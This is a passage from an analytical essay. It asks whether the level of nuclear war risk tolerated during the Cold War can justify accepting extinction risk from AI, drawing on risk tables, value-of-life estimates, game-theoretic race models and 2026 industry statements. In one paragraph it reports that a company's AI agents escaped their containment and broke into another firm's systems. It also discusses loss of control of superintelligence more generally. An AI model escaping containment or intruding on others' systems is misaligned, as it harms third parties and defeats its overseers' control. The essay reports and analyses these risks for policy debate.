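The next table starts from a 1% annual risk of full-scale nuclear war and applies the four adjustments in order. Each cell gives an illustrative assumption and the resulting limit on the total chance of extinction from AI.

| Adjustment | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: years that count as one decision | 45 years: 1 in 2.7 | 10 years: 1 in 10 | 1 year: 1 in 100 |
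| Severity: chance that a war ends humanity | 10%: 1 in 27 | 2%: 1 in 520 | 0.1%: 1 in 100,000 |
| Alternative: share of the risk that governments thought their weapons added | All: 1 in 27 | A tenth: 1 in 5,200 | A hundredth: 1 in 10 million |
| Benefit: reduction because AI offers gains | None: 1 in 27 | Half: 1 in 10,000 | Three-quarters: 1 in 40 million |

The lenient limit is about 1.5 million times the strict one, although both start from the same 1%. If governments believed their weapons reduced the risk, the limit is zero. Starting from the 1 in 200,000 a year that Hellman derived from accident standards would make every limit in the table roughly 2,000 times stricter.

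Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median 5% chance that AI causes extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. That is higher than even the lenient limit of 3.6% and about 500 times the middle one. The comparison is rough, because disempowerment is broader than extinction and the wording of such questions can change the answers a great deal.

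### What people pay to avoid death

Choices people make about other risks provide a check on a limit inferred from the Cold War. American agencies value safety measures by estimating how much people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying. They mostly infer this from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs, and researchers also study what people spend on products such as smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. The result is about $10 million for each death prevented.

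Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's national output, about $85,000. The best amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In his main example, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending could remove at most half of it, yet the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year. He also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions, including risks between zero and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, though it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it.

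Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of national output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He grants that the comparison is limited because the pandemic was short and nobody had worked out that 4% was the right amount. The $100,000 figure also has a weakness, because it relies on studies of wages and smoke alarms, which usually concern risks of around 1 in 10,000. People can't keep paying at the same rate for a reduction a hundred times as large, because they would run out of money.

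Even so, at $10 million a life, removing a 1% annual risk of a war that killed half the population would be worth $50,000 per person each year, or almost 60% of average income today. People in 1970 were poorer and would have paid a smaller share, but they did not behave as if ending the risk was worth anything close to that.

Cold War societies may not have believed the risk of nuclear war was 1%, or may have seen no policy that would remove it. Either explanation undermines the argument for using that risk as a benchmark for AI. If the Cold War and the labour market both reveal preferences about risk, the labour market is the better guide, because workers who take dangerous jobs for higher pay usually know something about the danger and receive the extra pay.

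Shulman and Thornley use the same method to argue that the American government spends too little on preventing catastrophes. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Using a low value of $7 million a life and a steep discount for the delay, they put the benefit at $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive, so their argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

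The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is the two philosophers' own judgment. The package's benefits would still cover its cost if it lowered the risk by a little over 0.06 points, and they think 0.5 is a better guess. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. The nuclear measures, such as taking American missiles off launch on warning and strengthening international inspections, would probably cost no more than $10 billion over the decade.

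If measures that cheap would make nuclear war noticeably less likely, the present level of risk is partly an error, and the Cold War level may have been too. A regulator who copied the Cold War level would then copy the error. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do. That uncertainty might justify rejecting a particular measure, but not leaving the size of the risk unstudied for decades.

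## Whether rivalry makes AI a forced choice

Cold War governments said an armed adversary left them no choice but to risk nuclear war. Some AI developers and strategists now say much the same about superintelligence. If whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else, the risk may be as hard to refuse as Truman thought the hydrogen bomb was. If not, developers are choosing to run the risk for the benefits, and the Cold War is a much poorer guide to how much risk anyone should accept.

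### What a rival might gain

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat is real. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. In their view, a state with the only superintelligence could gain a strategic monopoly over all the others. It might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that no warhead could get through. Either would destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate, on which nuclear deterrence depends.

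A lead in AI could also grow very quickly. York thought a few months' lead in hydrogen bombs would have mattered little, since weapons take years to build in large numbers. A company can immediately copy a finished AI system onto as many computers as it has. If the copies do AI research, they can help design a better system, which could then do the same. Researchers call a rapid cycle like this an intelligence explosion. If one happened, a country a few months behind might never catch up, so it would have more reason to fear being second than Truman had.

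Hendrycks and his co-authors also come closer than anyone else in this debate to citing the Cold War as a precedent for tolerating AI risk. They recall the slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Similar reasoning, they write, "could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. But they warn that if several powers reasoned this way, the result would be a global game of Russian roulette. They also mention Compton's reported limit of three in a million, a precedent for refusing such a gamble.

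This is plausible as a forecast about officials, since most of Kennedy's advisers favoured an attack on Cuba that might well have led to war. The slogan is weaker evidence about the public, because the British poll of 1961 found far less support for it than the American poll did.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence and does not conclude that a state has to build superintelligence first. Under its scheme, called mutual assured AI malfunction, each power threatens to sabotage any rival's attempt to build it. The methods range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The paper favours this over a moratorium because militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid and nobody has a reliable way to check that others are complying.

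Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that this kind of deterrence would slow everyone down, so it is an alternative to racing. They doubt it would be stable, because if AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack. Still, the argument shows that a rival's possible monopoly is a reason to stop the rival, and building first is only one way to do that.

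### A race in which both sides share the disaster

David Tan, a finance scholar, makes a more formal argument that competitors will deploy dangerous AI whatever the risk. He released his model in December 2025 and revised it the following May. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every cognitive task people can. One of them, the leader, deploys first. The outcome depends on five quantities:

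- V, the value of AGI if it works safely
- π, the chance that it does
- D, the cost of the catastrophe to each state if it doesn't
- I, the leader's investment
- S, the follower's share of the value

On average, the leader gets

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower gets

SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D is the expected cost of a catastrophe. It appears in both lines because a failed AGI would ruin both states, whichever of them deployed it. When a state compares leading with following, the two terms cancel, and it does better by leading whenever

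V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The loss from a catastrophe doesn't affect whether a state prefers to lead or follow, because the state suffers it either way. Suppose that AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, the investment is 10, each state loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. Each state would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 11. But a state that deploys also faces an expected loss of 100 from a possible catastrophe, so it is better off than in a world without AGI only if AGI is worth more than 122. Between 11 and 122, a range Tan calls the suicide region, each state rushes to deploy AGI even though this leaves it worse off on average than if nobody had deployed it.

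A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the loss rises from 1,000 to 10,000, each state still prefers leading to following whenever AGI is worth more than 11, but AGI now has to be worth more than 1,122 to justify the risk. A planner who counted both states' losses would require a value above 233 when the loss is 1,000 and above 2,233 when it is 10,000.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a first strike survives, so waiting gives it a payoff of about zero instead of a share in a disaster. Striking first is worthwhile only if

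V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is now the chance that the strike destroys all the enemy's weapons. With the same numbers, the gain from a first strike would have to exceed 122, or 1,122 if war is ten times as costly. Missile submarines and other forces that can survive an attack make a successful strike less likely, which raises the bar further. A costlier war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, a costlier disaster makes no difference to the choice between leading and following, and waiting doesn't protect the state that waits.

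This comparison slightly oversimplifies the nuclear case. Waiting kept a country safe only if the other side also waited. A leader who believed that enemy missiles were already on their way would have seen little safety in holding back, which is why several countries prepared to launch on warning. In those moments the Cold War resembled Tan's race. For most of the period, however, each government could expect to survive another day if it did nothing.

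### What the model assumes

Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other will deploy the same risky system. Suppose instead that the rival does so with probability r, and that otherwise nobody deploys. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is then better only when

V > (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π

This is Tan's race when r is 100% and his nuclear standoff when r is zero. In the table, the investment stays at 10 and the chance of safe AGI stays at 90%.

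| Chance that the rival deploys if you wait | Value needed to deploy if catastrophe costs 1,000 | Value needed if catastrophe costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 11 |
| 90% | 22 | 122 |
| 50% | 67 | 567 |
| 0% | 122 | 1,122 |

The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only if the rival is certain to go ahead. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000, even a one-in-ten chance that the rival holds back makes the required value 11 times as high. A state that takes the danger seriously therefore has good reason to find out what its rival would do.

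Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that he is modelling a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts this with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is greater than the advantage of being first. The two models are compatible, but they imply opposite conclusions about whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. Which one applies depends on whether the competitors can still influence each other's decisions.

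The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Rushing would be less attractive if the follower could expect a share, so Tan suggests that competitors agree in advance to divide the gains. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, the follower would need about 48% of the value for the competitive threshold to match the planner's. States that feared each other enough to race would find it hard to agree on such a division, let alone trust each other to honour it.

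A third assumption is that both sides' systems are equally safe. Tan relaxes it and finds that a state has a further reason to hurry if it thinks its own system is safer, because it believes it is saving the world from its rival's system. He calls this the saviour premium and sees it in the reasons Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI have given for joining the race. The premium can be very large. In the same example, a developer who thought its own AGI was 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 89% would prefer to deploy first if AGI had any value. A developer who thought the rival's system was one percentage point safer would prefer to deploy first only if that value were at least 22. Developers tend to think well of their own work, so this pressure could exist even if no developer is safer than the others.

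Tan's other remedy is to require a deposit from whoever deploys first, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To match the planner's standard, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each state would suffer in the catastrophe. He grants that nobody could post that much against global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless deployments. Inspections would help too, because a state that knew its rival was years behind could be more careful. But a state that learned its rival was about to finish might panic and deploy an unsafe system.

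He also predicts that a limited disaster, or warning shot, would not slow the race, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of a cost that cancels out. Events in the summer of 2026 were a small test of this prediction. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new AI models, which his model does not predict. But it released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable system, within weeks, so the delay was probably modest.

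### The case against compulsion

Even if a developer is sure that a rival will go ahead, building superintelligence first could only prevent the rival from using it as a weapon. It would not make the developer's own system safe. Suppose two countries would each build a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone. If one of them hurries and wins, the chance of extinction is still 10%, or higher if it skipped tests to save time. Superintelligence built in haste would therefore threaten its owner directly, whereas a nuclear arsenal was supposed to reduce the danger to the country that owned it.

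*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers, the first two familiar from earlier arms races. A country that starts a race may lose it, and the race may lead to war. Military AI could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a government that was falling behind might let machines make launch decisions, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides in a confrontation might expect to win. The third danger is that people lose control of AI altogether, because competitors spend less time on safety, keep their work secret and loosen restraints to finish first.

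A government might accept the third danger to escape the first, but that makes sense only if being second would be close to total defeat. Rendall and his co-authors report serious doubts that it would be. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, and others expect that spies would soon steal any advantage. Rendall and his co-authors leave the question open, since people may be no better at predicting what superintelligence could do than gorillas are at predicting what people can do. But a second-place country might keep its deterrent, which is a reason to doubt that S is near zero.

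It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States, many of them in the technology industry, have almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. American policy has been inconsistent as well. The US government let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government convinced that it was in a race for survival would hardly have done.

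Public statements, however, are weak evidence about a secret programme. The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was real although Washington had no information about it, and the German atomic bomb programme was much weaker than feared. American officials could easily be wrong about China in either direction. Rendall and his co-authors also warn that talk of a race could provoke one, which is the security dilemma again. If so, a government that says its rival left it no choice may be partly responsible for the rival's behaviour.

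Companies have a weaker claim than states to be acting under compulsion. A government that kept nuclear weapons could say it was protecting its citizens from conquest. A company that slows down risks losing customers, investors and staff. That may destroy the company, but other firms can take over its work and its employees can find other jobs. Rivalry with China also can't explain why the leading Western developers have to race each other, because most of them are American and the United States would still have the others if one paused.

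The US government could also slow all the American companies at once. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. These cases show that the government can restrain companies even while they compete, although they concerned access to finished models, and stopping the training of new ones would be harder. A company could reply that a law binding only American firms would let China catch up. This serious objection makes the companies' case depend on what China would do.

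A joint slowdown would answer the objection if each side could check that the other was complying. But training an AI system leaves no trace like the debris from a hydrogen bomb test, and Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement could become harder to enforce over time, though it might still give safety researchers several more years.

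Some safer steps don't require any agreement. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping AI under control. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. States could share methods of aligning AI in the same way. Some of these methods might also make AI more capable, which would make governments reluctant to share them. Still, as long as easy measures like this remain untried, it is hard to argue that a country has no safer choice than to race.

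### How arms-race reasoning affects safety limits

Talk of a race can also change who decides how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used a supposed race with China to set aside safety limits that date from the Cold War. It also argues that these groups have decided for themselves how much risk AI may pose, when that decision belongs to the public.

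They rely mainly on Chauncey Starr, the engineer who inferred acceptable risk from accident statistics. Starr worked during a real arms race, helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and thought Truman was right to use it. Yet he proposed strict numerical limits for nuclear power. He thought technologists in a democracy should only measure risks, and he considered it a mark of autocracy when experts also decided how much risk people should bear.

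Khlaaf and West worry most about current military uses of AI, such as systems that help commanders make decisions. They argue that general-purpose models fail in unpredictable ways and that adversaries could exploit the flaws. A military that relaxed its safety standards to get ahead of China might therefore become weaker. This is a useful reply to the claim that safety is a luxury in a race, because it holds even for someone who cares only about winning.

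Their history is less convincing. They write that Americans largely settled the limits for dangerous technologies through broad democratic deliberation, even during the Cold War. That may fairly describe civil nuclear power, but military analysts set limits for weapon accidents in secret, loosened them for weapons that were ready for use, and set none for war. The Cold War is therefore a precedent both for setting safety limits and for relaxing them when the threat from an adversary seemed to require it.

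A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic partly supports their argument but also complicates it. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), Anthropic wanted extra safeguards on military use of its models. The Pentagon rejected them as an infringement of its authority and declared the company a threat to the supply chain. By September 2026 it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that it needed to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". The dispute shows that leaving the decision to government does not guarantee caution.

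### What people said in 2026

During 2026 the people building AI began to discuss its risks much more openly, and they disagreed about whether anyone was forcing them to run those risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In his account, people could not avoid powerful AI, but quick and intelligent action could make it less dangerous.

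In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The letter, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to create the means of pacing AI development. The blog post emphasises that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and did not ask for an immediate change of pace.

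Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized the signatories' position as a belief that no lab could risk slowing down alone. On this view, competition forces each company to keep going, but companies and governments could still choose to slow down together. This claim is more careful than Truman's "we have no choice", and it gives governments something to do. It also means that the lack of an agreement is a poor excuse for anyone who has not tried to reach one.

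The argument reached a much larger audience in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

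Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, the same as the familiar figure for nuclear war. But his estimate is for extinction, which few analysts think a nuclear war would cause. A 1% yearly risk is also about 100 times the upper limit that Starr proposed for each person's yearly risk of death from nuclear power. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cites other well-known estimates of 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

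These numbers have the same weaknesses as the early guesses about nuclear war. Axios explains that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about something new, much as some of the experts in Lugar's survey seem to have used 50%. Some critics suspected that Anthropic was using fear as marketing before selling shares to the public. That motive doesn't fit Coxon well, because he told Axios that he had left two months before he would have received his equity.

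Many people reacted with alarm and asked why anyone would build something its own makers thought could kill everyone. Axios compared the odds to a Boeing safety chief telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The number of views measures attention rather than agreement, so it can't replace a poll. Still, the public heard these estimates while there was time to act on them, whereas Kennedy's odds for the Cuban crisis appeared in print three years after it ended. If people go on to tolerate the risk from AI, it will be harder to explain that by saying they weren't told.

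Coxon's word "gambling" implies that the companies are choosing to take the risk. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence implies the same, since a ban makes sense only if developers can choose not to build it. At the Pentagon, Michael dismissed what Claims Journal quotes him as calling a "doom loop" of fears about lost jobs and the destruction of humanity. He thought that the market, cooperation within the industry and work with government could reduce the harms. He did not call the risk unavoidable or argue that it was worth taking. Someone with his view does not need the nuclear benchmark, because they would consider the remaining risk small.

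OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was less confident, writing that same week that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Amodei then called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him the same day and promised outside testers the same access as OpenAI's own staff. Anthropic has also proposed rules for the most advanced models, though Altman says the two companies still differ significantly on regulation. Amodei and Altman both treat the speed of the race as something the companies can change.

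Altman also gave the clearest example of an accepted risk. Stanciuc quotes his view that people should put up with "some bad things happening", by which Altman meant hacks, scams and misuse, in return for what AI can do for them. Altman did not think the world should accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control, so his argument doesn't support a 1% limit on extinction risk. His argument is about AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, and doesn't depend on rivalry.

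None of these people argued that the public should live with the risk from AI because it had lived with the risk of nuclear war. AI leaders who have compared the two have usually done so to argue that the risk from AI should be reduced. In 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hinton and many others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rendall and his co-authors use the nuclear record to warn against complacency, since people have come to act as if deterrence will work forever merely because it has worked so far.

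### What a nuclear benchmark would require

The nuclear record could justify a level of risk from AI only if a rival posed about as serious a threat as the one Cold War governments faced. The Soviet Union had an army in the middle of Europe and, from 1949, atomic bombs. The corresponding threat today would be a rival that was close to building superintelligence, likely to deploy it and able to use it to dominate others. The case that superintelligence could provide such power is plausible, but the evidence that a rival state is rushing to build it is much weaker. The threat would also have to come from the rival and not from the technology, because building superintelligence first is no defence if the main fear is that it escapes everyone's control.

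Developers would also have to show that they had no safer option. Kavka defended the nuclear threat only where it was probably necessary to prevent a terrible offence, and the same condition should apply here. A government would have to compare racing with a joint slowdown, shared safety research, mandatory testing and efforts to deter a rival's project, and find that racing carried the least risk. It might reasonably reject one of these alternatives, such as an agreement nobody could verify. Rejecting all of them would require evidence that neither the companies nor Washington had produced by the autumn of 2026, when many of them were still asking for the tools to slow down.

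Finally, the choice would have to be made by an elected government that states the estimated risk openly and answers to voters for the decision. Executives and researchers can supply the estimate, but by Starr's standard they have no special right to decide what risk others should bear. Cold War governments had the authority to decide but never told the public the odds, so a benchmark for AI would have to be stricter than the nuclear record on disclosure. Even a vote in the United States would leave out most of the people an AI failure could kill, as American elections during the Cold War left out the people of neutral countries.
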